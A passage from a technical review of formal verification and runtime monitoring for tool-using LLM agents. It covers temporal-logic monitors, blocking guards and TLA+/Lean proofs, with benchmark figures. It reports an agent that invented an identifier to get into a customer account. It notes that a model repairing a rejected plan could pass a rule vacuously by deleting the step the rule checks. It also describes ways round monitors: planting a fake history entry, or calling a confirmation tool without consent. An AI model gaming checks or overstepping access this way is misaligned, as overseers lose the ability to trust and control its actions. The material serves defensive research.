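- f W g, "weak until", is true if f stays true up to a position where g is true, or up to the end if there is no such position.

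Under these definitions, every formula has a verdict once the run ends. For example, F done is false on a finished log that never reached "done".

During a run, the monitor knows only the beginning of the trace. It can work out what the remaining events must satisfy by rewriting the formula after each event. Take the rule ¬isolate W ask, which forbids isolating a computer before requesting approval:

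| Next event | What the rest of the run must satisfy |
|---|---|
| the agent requests approval | true (nothing more) |
| the agent isolates the computer | false (the run has broken the rule) |
| anything else | ¬isolate W ask |

These three formulas are the states of the monitor, which is a finite automaton like the ones Agentproof builds from its policies. No event can turn F resolve into "false", so the monitor can only keep the agent from finishing until it has resolved the incident.

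Rules can also interact. Suppose an agent must email a customer before finishing and must never email a customer after deleting their record. If it deletes the record first, it hasn't broken either rule yet, but it can no longer comply with both. A monitor that handles the rules separately allows the deletion and later blocks the email. A monitor for the combined formula blocks the deletion, because no continuation would satisfy the formula. The combined monitor checks what is still possible, as CTL does, but it considers only what the rules allow, not what the agent is able to do.

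### Trace checking under the name of model checking

The preprint *AgentVerify* (2026) has "LTL Model Checking" in its subtitle and defines its task as deciding whether all possible runs of an agent satisfy a set of formulas. It notes that the task reduces to trace checking when the model comes from an observed run, as it does in the paper's experiments. A mapping labels each logged event with one of about 120 states, such as "writing to the database". The analyser then encodes the recorded run as a single path and checks it for violations. It never explores steps the agent didn't take, so a pass doesn't establish whether the next run will satisfy the formulas.

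The test used 15 synthetic scenarios of 8 to 42 steps, each paired with a safe version, and an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo. The trace analyser was 86.67% accurate, compared with 80.00% for contracts that check each action separately and 46.67% for a set of 20 hand-coded rules. The gap between the analyser and the contracts is one scenario out of 15 and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.43). Since the contracts don't check sequences, most of the violations must have been detectable from a single action. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the value of temporal logic.

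AgentVerify also has a runtime monitor, which scored only 6.67%. It waits a fixed number of steps for a required event, and the violations it missed spanned more steps than that. This is a flaw in the monitor's design rather than in monitoring generally, since a single history bit can record that a deletion has occurred, however long ago it was. Dantas and colleagues rated AgentVerify as having a high risk of bias.

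### What a log has to record

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports a much larger test, on logs that other researchers had published. Kekatos and colleagues replayed the logs through MonPoly, an existing monitor whose formulas can refer to data and elapsed time. They wrote five rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

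| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo with GPT-4o, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attacks assembled from harmless-looking calls | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The monitoring seems to be correct, since two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same number of STAC chains. The figure for R-Judge is low because it mostly covers bad advice, misinformation and privacy leaks in text, none of which show up in the sequence of calls.

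The AgentDojo results provide only limited evidence about temporal rules. Each run has one user message, at the start, and no tool for requesting approval, so no log can contain an approval. The rule "risky actions need an earlier approval" therefore fires on every risky action, and a list of tool names would work just as well. In the banking tasks, the rules fired on 97.4% of the successful attacks but also on 79.2% of ordinary runs, since ordinary banking tasks involve payments too.

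Other logs do contain approvals. Kekatos and colleagues looked at 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. In 52.5% of them, the user gave permission before the agent changed any data, compared with 0.6% for STAC. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks a rule would catch.

A rule that depends on the history did better. It flags a transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. Compared with flagging every unapproved transfer, this rule reduced false alarms in ordinary banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also caught fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2%. There were only 25 ordinary runs, but false alarms also fell clearly across a pool of 700 runs from many models.

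However, an attacker can tamper with the history. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line formatted like an account entry, the attacker's account counted as known in 94% of the 403 runs that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if a lookup made by the agent had returned the name. The planted line stopped working, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get past the rule.

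The 29.3% is the share of ordinary runs in which a blocking monitor would have intervened at least once. The study did not re-run any agents, and some might have found a permitted way to finish after being blocked.

### Automata learned from logs

If nobody has drawn the workflow graph, logs can supply one. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build it in three steps:

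1. They reduce every message to an activity, such as the name of the tool, and arrange the runs in a tree where runs with the same beginning share a branch.
2. They merge all nodes that the same activity leads to.
3. They delete each merged transition that occurs exactly once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

On twelve public datasets, this gave automata with 7 to 43 states, one for each activity plus a starting state. The automata replayed held-out runs almost completely and rejected nearly all shuffled runs, so they capture something about order. Cho and colleagues use them to predict an agent's next step and to spot runs that are going to fail, both sensible uses of a summary of typical behaviour.

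The tree from step 1 is not enough to prove an AG formula. It contains only recorded behaviour, so it is an under-approximation. Any violation in the tree did happen, but a pass means only that no recorded run broke the rule.

Step 2 adds paths that no run has followed. Suppose that in one run the agent gathers evidence, requests approval, gathers more evidence and then isolates the computer. Merging the two evidence steps creates a path from the first straight to isolation.

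Step 3 removes the rare behaviour that matters most for safety. If one run in 10,000 contains an isolation straight after a virus scan, and other runs continue differently from there, Step 3 deletes that violation from the model. The finished automaton may therefore include behaviour the agent lacks and omit behaviour it has, so neither a pass nor a fail on the automaton carries over to the agent without further evidence.

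Recording more runs helps capture common behaviour. Cho and colleagues prove that if each of r transitions appears in a run with probability at least p, then (1/p) × ln(r/δ) independent runs will contain all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in one run in 10,000, the bound rises to about 69,300. Nobody knows p for a transition that hasn't occurred yet. E. M. Gold showed in 1967 that observed runs alone can't identify the automaton behind them, because any finite set of runs is compatible with an agent that can also do things those runs don't show.

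### Blocking calls during a run

A monitor that blocks tool calls can prevent violations that a log would only reveal afterwards, but it may also stop the agent from doing its job. Several studies have measured this effect, with quite different results.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven open-weight models artificial procedures that required 2 to 50 tool calls, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools had names like `tool_a` and did integer arithmetic, so failures had little to do with subject knowledge. A run's compliance score was the weighted share of rules it satisfied. The rules covered such things as the order, number and arguments of calls.

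In one setting, the monitor blocked a violating call and issued a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models (from 0.596 to 0.867 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and fell slightly for the other two. The share of correct answers rose by about two percentage points on average. In a stricter setting, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance was then 0.530, lower than with no enforcement. Two other models also had their worst scores in this setting. An agent cannot recover once its run has ended, and the steps it never reaches count against its score.

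The study also shows that checking only an agent's answers can miss errors in the order of its calls. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall call order.

Elkoussy and Perez used the same score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, with compliance as half of the reward. On two kinds of procedure excluded from training, the model's accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. The reward also included correct answers and similarity to a reference solution, so the gain isn't due to the temporal rules alone.

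In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath and colleagues describe a monitor called Agent-C. Before each tool call, it uses a constraint solver to check whether the calls so far, followed by the new one, have any continuation that satisfies the policy. If not, the language model has to generate a different call. The policy can refer to data, for example to require that a refund go to the original payment method or a gift card.

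They tested it on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy:

| Model | Retail, unguarded | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, unguarded | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

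Blocking raised the number of useful runs a lot for the weaker model and a little for the two stronger ones. A task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure in both settings, so the table doesn't show how many of those completions the monitor prevented. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 44% longer than without a guard.

DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether the agent is following the policy, instead reduced Qwen3-32B's retail figure from 25.5% to 9.6%. AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks, at 38.7%, but about a fifth of its runs broke the policy.

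All of Agent-C's runs complied with the policy. This mostly follows from Kamath and colleagues' proof that every run that ends normally satisfies the formal policy. The guarantee depends on accurate records. They added a tool called `action_confirmed` to τ-bench to record confirmations, but an agent could call it without the customer having agreed.

**MENTOR.** Agents often respond to a blocked call by trying it again, so *MENTOR* both blocks calls and suggests what to do next. Anand and colleagues compile the rules into a graph in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their outcomes. At each point, the graph marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and those that bring the agent closer to meeting its open obligations. For example, if the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the distance check.

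A task passed only if all five runs of it succeeded, a much stricter test than Agent-C's. On airline tasks, the share that passed rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, it rose from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The last difference is well within the margin of error.

With the open model Gemma 4, the retail figure was 16% without a guard, 19% to 21% with three other guards, and 40% with MENTOR. One of the three, AgentSpec, used rules that Anand and colleagues produced with MENTOR's translation process, so the gap suggests that the advice matters more than the blocking. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advice, however, because AgentSpec interpreted tool outputs with fixed keywords, while MENTOR used a language model.

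### The finding that 94% of blocked actions left few safe completions

One τ-bench study seems to contradict the evidence above. Its verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues highlight the study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completions.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, not a temporal monitor. Its prompt contained the company's rules, and it judged each proposed tool call. After three rejections in a turn, the agent's last proposal went through anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs.

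| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Agents almost never completed tasks safely without the verifier, and safe completions didn't fall in any row when it was added. The study shows that this verifier failed to make weak agents safe, not that blocking stopped them from completing tasks safely.

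The 94% comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The model made up an identifier in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. Even with the verifier, nearly every retail task that GPT-OSS-20B completed contained a violation, so the verifier evidently let many through. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results, much like the lookup rule for payees.

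Runs with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although some of those went to a planning step that the basic agent didn't have. The verifier's rejections appear to have reduced task completion only slightly. Agents completed 18.7% of the tasks in which the verifier rejected a call and no tool error occurred, compared with 21.3% of the tasks with neither a rejection nor a tool error. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the main finding as very low because nobody has replicated it.

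### What each kind of check catches

The closest thing to a direct comparison is still the 97-task experiment with CaMeLoT and CaMeL's run-time policies, and those policies examine single calls. For rules about order, we have to compare what the methods can detect in principle:

| Problem | Check before the run | Monitor during the run |
|---|---|---|
| a branch that skips approval and that no run has taken | finds it in advance | blocks the call when an agent takes the branch |
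| a state from which the agent can never finish | finds it with AG EF done | generally can't tell it from a slow run |
| a required step that the agent leaves out | finds it with an AF formula | refuses to let the agent finish |
| a refund to the wrong account, where a tool supplies the number | can at most warn that it might happen | compares the actual numbers |
| an error handler that is missing from the model | misses it | blocks the handler's call, if that call goes through the monitor |

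The results in the first column assume a model that covers every step, but there may be no such model for an agent that rewrites its plan as it runs. A monitor can handle new plans because it reads calls as the agent makes them. Dantas and colleagues object that a monitor can't evaluate actions the agent hasn't generated yet. Agent-C and MENTOR partly address this by checking that the agent still has a way to comply with the rules, but neither can guarantee that the agent will take it.

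The timing of a check matters most when actions are hard to undo. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent in the middle of a transaction can do harm. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and then try to book a replacement that the rules forbid. A monitor that checks only the current call would block the booking and leave the customer without a flight. A check of the whole plan could have rejected the plan before the agent cancelled the original flight.

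## Whether the formula and the model say what was meant

A check of the flight plan in advance helps only if somebody has written the right rule and the model matches the plan. A model checker takes the formula and the model as given. If the formula misstates the requirement, or the model misstates the program, the checker computes a correct answer to the wrong question. It can't detect either error on its own, because the requirement and the program aren't part of its input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, sum up the two errors as "the model is not the code" and "the spec is not the intent". (Both work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification.)

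### From a request to a formula

The security rules in CaMeLoT don't cover what the user asked for, so a plan can satisfy all of them and still not do the task. In their third experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues derived extra formulas from the user's prompt. The language model chooses from ten templates, such as "b only after a", and fills in the names of tools, rather than writing CTL itself. An ordinary program rejects unknown names and compiles the rest, so "b only after a" becomes AG(call_b → a_called).

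They tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 AgentDojo tasks. For each task, they took the known correct solution, kept the steps that change something, such as sending a message, and compared them with the side effects that the extracted formulas required. The two matched exactly on 85 tasks (87.6%). They accepted three more because the model had correctly treated an action as conditional. Banking was the weakest area, with 12 of 16. The score covers only the choice of tools, so a formula with the right tools in the wrong order would not lower it.

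In the study, four language models also wrote CTL formulas directly. A formula counts as clean here if its syntax is valid and it uses only known names.

| Who wrote the CTL | Tasks with only clean formulas | Clean formulas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12 of 97 | 182 of 655 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79 of 97 | 574 of 612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 of 97 | 551 of 554 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96 of 97 | 493 of 494 |
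| a program, from templates filled in by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97 of 97 | 182 of 182 |

The weakest model mostly failed by inventing names. For Haiku, the templates prevented only one bad formula, so preventing bad formulas is a weak reason to use them with any recent model. A better reason may be that a person can review 182 formulas of ten known kinds more easily than 494 of any kind. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't measure which set came closer to what the users wanted.

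The final test used 20 cases, each with one correct plan and one that breaks the requirement. Every correct plan satisfied the extracted formula, every bad plan violated it, and the extracted formulas agreed with handwritten ones. But the cases were written to exercise the templates, so the result doesn't show how many real requests fit a template.

Even a request that can be written as a CTL formula can lose part of its meaning. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The extracted formula, AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions → EF(call_update_password)), is also true of a plan that changes the password every time. It omits the user's condition, and no formula could express that condition over CaMeLoT's models, because they leave out branch conditions.

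### Why a valid formula can be the wrong one

Handwritten formulas can go wrong in the same way. The first policy in the CaMeLoT paper begins "An incident ticket must exist for all steps" and then requires the agent to resolve or escalate the ticket before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues' formula for it amounts to AG(open → AF closed). This covers only the second requirement, so an agent that never opens a ticket satisfies the formula.

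Translating the first half literally doesn't work either. AG open is false for every plan, because no ticket exists in the initial state. The policy's author presumably meant that the agent should open a ticket before doing anything important, so someone has to decide which actions are important.

A parser accepts all of these formulas. An algorithm can decide whether two CTL formulas are equivalent, but that helps only if somebody already has a correct formula to compare against.

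Benchmarks have correct answers to compare with. Planetarium tests translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a problem consists of objects, starting facts and a goal. Dantas and colleagues report in their review of 38 studies that GPT-4o wrote syntactically valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its problems were equivalent to the reference. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

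Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field, and these figures are their main evidence. This evidence is weak for agents in late 2026 because GPT-4o dates from 2024, a PDDL problem is not a temporal formula, and the figures come from a single benchmark that the review cites through another survey.

The review rates the certainty of this claim as Very Low on GRADE, a scale from medicine. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four weaknesses: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, narrow test domains and too little data. Seven of the nine main claims end at Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

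The other two claims are rated Moderate. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark. The other is that language models write syntactically correct LTL more than 90% of the time, though again, correct syntax doesn't show that a formula means what was intended. Three of the four studies cited for the LTL claim are about translating language into logic in general. When three of the review's authors repeated the screening, all three judged those studies outside the review's scope. The repeated search also found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

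Newer systems still produce formal statements that are valid but don't say what was meant. Tolmach and Klaus cite a 2026 result in which an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in the proof assistant Lean but stated only 60.5% of them faithfully.

### Formulas that pass without testing anything

The approval rule AG(isolate → asked) is vacuously true of any plan that never isolates a computer, because "isolate" is false in every state and an implication with a false first part is true. A plan that stops immediately satisfies five of the seven rules that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote for their security agent. It fails only AF isolate and A[¬isolate U confirmed], because those two require something to happen.

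A vacuous pass is often harmless. A plan that summarises an email doesn't need to isolate anything, so the rule should let it through. But if the user asked for an isolation, the pass is misleading. A language model told to repair a rejected plan could also get a vacuous pass by deleting the isolation step.

The simplest test is to check EF isolate too. If it is false, the approval rule passed vacuously. When the model over-approximates the real plan, a false result also holds for that plan, so the warning is reliable. A true result is less informative because the path to the isolation may be dead code.

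A more general test replaces part of the formula with a constant that makes the formula harder to satisfy. Take the seven-state workflow without the arrow from s1 to s5, so that the approval rule holds:

- Replacing "asked" with "false" gives AG ¬isolate. This fails because the agent can reach s3, so "asked" made a difference to the verdict.
- Replacing "isolate" with "true" gives AG asked. This fails at s0, so "isolate" made a difference as well.

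If the formula stays true after a replacement, the replaced part was irrelevant. Suppose a bug in the translator sets "asked" to true from the start. The rule then holds whatever the agent does. Checking EF isolate doesn't reveal the bug, since the agent does isolate computers, but checking AG asked does, since it now holds.

One can also introduce an error into the plan on purpose. Deleting the approval request from a plan that isolates a computer should make the rule fail. If the rule still passes, either the formula or the labels are wrong.

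Impossible assumptions make a result vacuous too. Tolmach and Klaus describe a system that translated a deliberately false step into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable. In model checking, fairness constraints that no path can meet have the same effect.

A formula can pass all of these tests and still check the wrong thing. The approval rule depends on both of its parts, yet it allows an isolation after a refusal. To catch that, someone has to think of a run that includes a refusal and decide whether the rule should allow it.

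### When a language model writes the model

Ramani and colleagues had a language model write both the Kripke structure and the LTL formula. They used plans from PlanBench, a set of planning problems in plain English, and reduced the task to deciding whether a plan is valid.

The prompt contained one worked example. The language model wrote a NuSMV model with a Boolean variable for each fact and a "stage" variable that steps through the plan's actions. Each action changes the facts only if its preconditions hold. The formula was F goal, and NuSMV checked whether the model satisfied it. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly.

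| Model | F1 with NuSMV | Outputs with no verdict | F1 when judging directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 34.6% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 6.9% | 99.7% |

Both models had higher F1 scores without the model checker, even though the scores with NuSMV leave out the cases that produced no verdict. For GPT-5, using NuSMV also took three times as long. The errors of GPT-5 with NuSMV were mostly rejections of valid plans. It rejected about 7% of the valid plans, while 99.4% of the plans it accepted were valid.

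The lower accuracy comes with a model that a person can inspect. Ramani and colleagues inspected their models only superficially, and they mention several that passed verification without fully capturing the plan's intent. A correct verdict is weak evidence that the model is correct. If a language model overlooks a precondition in the plan, it will probably omit it from the model it writes, and NuSMV will then accept a plan that violates that precondition.

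### The debate over AI-written models of code

In September 2026, the same question came up for ordinary software. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that Claude Opus 5.5 had formalised the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, using Lean and sometimes TLA+, which TraceFix also uses. According to Tolmach and Klaus, a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of parallel steps. Some readers concluded that verifying software now took only a prompt, but others replied that nobody knew what the proofs verified.

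Tolmach and Klaus partly agree with the critics. They accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. A developer can confirm a reported bug in the code itself, however bad the model was, but has no such independent check for a report of "no violation".

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, objected to the claim that formal methods would solve agentic software development once and for all. Wayne has taught and promoted TLA+ for years. His post concentrates on requirements that TLA+ can't express directly, because it can state only what is true of every single run. CTL can express some of them:

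| Kind of requirement | Example | In CTL |
|---|---|---|
| something is possible | a player can win the game | EF won |
| a limit on the number of steps | the computer is on within two steps of pressing the power button | AG(power → (on ∨ AX(on ∨ AX on))) |
| a comparison between runs | energy-saving mode never uses more energy than normal mode | no |
| real time | the answer arrives within five seconds | no, only steps |
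| an idea that nobody can formalise | the app recognises birds | no |

Wayne points out that extra variables can get around some of these limits, for example by recording the history of a run, as history bits do in CTL models. No formal method has a workaround for the last row, which includes many rules for agents, such as "Don't send anything embarrassing."

### How faithful the models are

The SIGOPS post *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, by the team behind the benchmark SysMoBench, gives figures on AI-written models of real code. The team asked Claude to model the Raft code in etcd, a distributed database. Raft is a protocol that lets a group of servers agree on a sequence of commands. Claude's model passed the syntax check and ran without errors, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and had little to do with etcd.

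SysMoBench tests how well language models write formal models of eleven such systems. Leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax, about 46% on agreement with the code's behaviour, and 41% on whether the formal model satisfied the required properties.

A model of ZooKeeper, another system in which servers elect a leader, contained two mistakes. When a server changes its vote, the real program overwrites the old vote, but the model kept both, so it reached states that the program never enters. The model also rejected messages from a later election round, whereas the program first updates its own round number and then processes them.

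The preservation theorem requires an over-approximation, a model that includes all of the program's behaviour, and both mistakes leave some out. Refusing the messages removes behaviour that occurs in every election. Keeping both votes adds a false outcome and removes the true one, in which only the new vote remains. An AG formula can therefore hold in either model and fail in the program.

The scores are for language models without an agent's tools. The SysMoBench team is also developing Specula, an agent that reads the code and carries out the whole modelling process, and reports that it gets full marks on the current tasks. So AI systems can write models that match real code, at least as far as the benchmark can measure.

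### Comparing a model with recorded runs

SysMoBench measures that match by trace validation. In *Trace Validation*, Kuppe describes mapping a program's recorded states to states of the TLA+ model. A checker then tests whether the model allows the recorded sequence. Trace validation therefore compares a log with the model, rather than with a rule as the monitors discussed earlier do.

Validating the model against logs can expose an error handler that is missing from the model. If a log shows that a timeout handler took the workflow directly from state s1 to isolating a computer, and the model has no matching transition, validation fails and shows the developer where to add one.

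SysMoBench splits each log into single transitions, each with the state before, the action and the state after, and computes a pass rate for every action. In one case, one of a lock's actions had no score because the recorded runs never used it. Kuppe also notes that the method covers only some of the possible executions.

Trace validation also can't detect a model that allows too much. If every state had an arrow to every other state, the model would accept any log, but hardly any safety rule would hold on it. Requiring a model both to accept all logs and to satisfy the rules therefore helps rule out models that allow too little or too much.

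Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), by Rohan Padhye and Wayne, describes a project that used both kinds of pressure. Antithesis sells a testing platform, and Wayne joined the company after writing the post on TLA+, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. The company had earlier reported, in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, that Raft's formal specification omits details such as snapshot installation. It says it keeps finding bugs in every major implementation it tests, even though researchers have proved the protocol correct.

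Padhye and Wayne had Claude Fable 5.2 derive TLA+ models from the code of two widely used Raft libraries, one from etcd and one from the company HashiCorp. They reviewed the safety properties by hand and chose which features to include. Then they alternated between model checking, tests on the company's platform and attempts at a proof, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model. They stopped when they could prove the model safe and every test run conformed to it.

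The proofs establish, among other things, that two servers never lead in the same term. They apply to the modelled features of the patched libraries. The link between the proofs and the code still rests on a finite number of test runs, though these provided many opportunities to expose a mismatch.

A company can also continue the comparison after deployment. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes a tool at the monitoring company Datadog that does this with TLA+ specifications. Datadog reports that the tool exposed a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

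Trace validation should be easier for agents than for databases, because the orchestrator already handles every tool call and can log it. Nikolaou and colleagues ran many of the plans they had checked, but they do not report comparing the models with the tool calls that followed. Such a comparison could have shown, for example, whether the models include runs that stop with an error.

The checker can also be wrong. Konnov (2026), in *Who checks the model checkers?*, reports that in early 2026 developers were still finding non-trivial bugs in TLC and Apalache, the two main checkers for TLA+. Konnov's project automatically generates TLA+ specifications, runs both checkers on them and looks for cases where their verdicts differ. The need for such testing is growing because people now use AI to write new checkers.

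### Proof as an alternative to a finite model

TLC explores states one at a time, so its users have to choose a small, fixed configuration, such as three servers. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a post by one of the benchmark's co-authors, contrasts this with proof, which can cover all configurations at once. The usual way to prove a safety rule is to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the rule.

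Take the program that counts rounds of evidence-gathering, but let the limit be any number N ≥ 1 instead of 3. The program allows another round only if the count is below N, and the unapproved isolation at s5 requires a count above N. The invariant is "the count is at most N, and the agent is not at s5":

- It is true at the start, where the count is 0.
- The first round sets the count to 1, which is at most N. Another round adds 1 to a count below N, so the result is still at most N.
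- The step to s5 requires a count above N, which the invariant rules out.

Since s5 is the only state with an unapproved isolation, the approval rule holds for every N. A model checker that includes the counter would need a separate check for each value of N. The approval rule isn't an inductive invariant by itself, because at s1 with a count of N + 1 the rule still holds but the next step can break it. An inductive proof needs an extra condition on the count, and finding that condition is the part that takes ingenuity.

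Language models have become good at generating proofs. In *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, posted in August 2026, Helwer writes that people used to choose between proving a system correct with great effort and checking a finite model, which took about 20% of the effort and gave perhaps 80% of the confidence. Now they can pay a company for a decent chance of an automatically generated proof. Helwer expects finite-state checking to remain useful mainly for generating tests and checking logs, as in trace validation. Ordinary engineers can also understand it, but Helwer doubts that this will be enough to keep it relevant.

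Helwer uses "finite-state" to mean checkers like TLC that list states individually, and contrasts them with symbolic checkers. CaMeLoT uses nuXmv, which is symbolic, but Helwer's argument about effort still applies because CaMeLoT's models are also finite.

For agent workflows, I would expect the argument to matter most where a finite model imposes an artificial bound.

TraceFix allows three messages per channel by default, whereas a proof could cover channels of any length. A model checker can check a graph of a dozen nodes in milliseconds, so a proof would add little there.

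A checker also gives a definite answer whether a rule holds or fails, and when the rule fails, it can usually print a counterexample. A failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the rule is false or the prover just didn't find the proof. Failed proof attempts are still common on hard problems. TLAPS-Bench has 265 statements to prove about 95 specifications, and the best language model proved 44.3% of the 70 hardest.

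*Lean4Agent* applies proof to agent workflows. Each step has a contract listing the conditions that must hold before it and those that should hold after it. A language model writes the contracts from the step's instructions, and Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. In one workflow for fixing software, the final step had to verify a fix using evidence from an earlier step, but the workflow ran each step without the previous conversation. Lean reported the missing information, which a check on the order of tool calls would not have caught.

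To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows and their contracts for each of two benchmarks. They picked three workflows that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five language models:

| Benchmark | Tasks solved, passing workflows | Tasks solved, failing workflows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems from SWE-Bench Verified | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 points |
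| 100 questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 points |

Workflows that passed the check did better with all five models on both benchmarks, so the check seems to be a useful filter. But each group had only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the difference. The passing workflows for software also tended to have better retry loops and more precise variables, which may have helped whether or not Lean checked the workflows.

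The passing workflows still failed on about 42% of the software problems. These failures are consistent with the proofs, which assume that a language model can fulfil each step's contract. *Lean4Agent* tests that assumption afterwards on recorded runs. It uses Lean for conditions that Lean can decide, Python programs for some others, and a language model to judge those written only in plain English. Checking whether the proof applies to the running agent therefore depends on logs, as it does for a finite model.

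A proof about the orchestrator alone can avoid assumptions about the language model. If the orchestrator blocks every isolation call until "asked" is true, the approval rule holds whatever the language model outputs. Such a proof can also apply directly to the orchestrator's code instead of a separate model of it. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires. The proof took years of expert work. AI has made code-level proofs much easier to produce, but Padhye and Wayne note that two leading AI projects of this kind handle only single-threaded code, and many orchestrators run tool calls in parallel.
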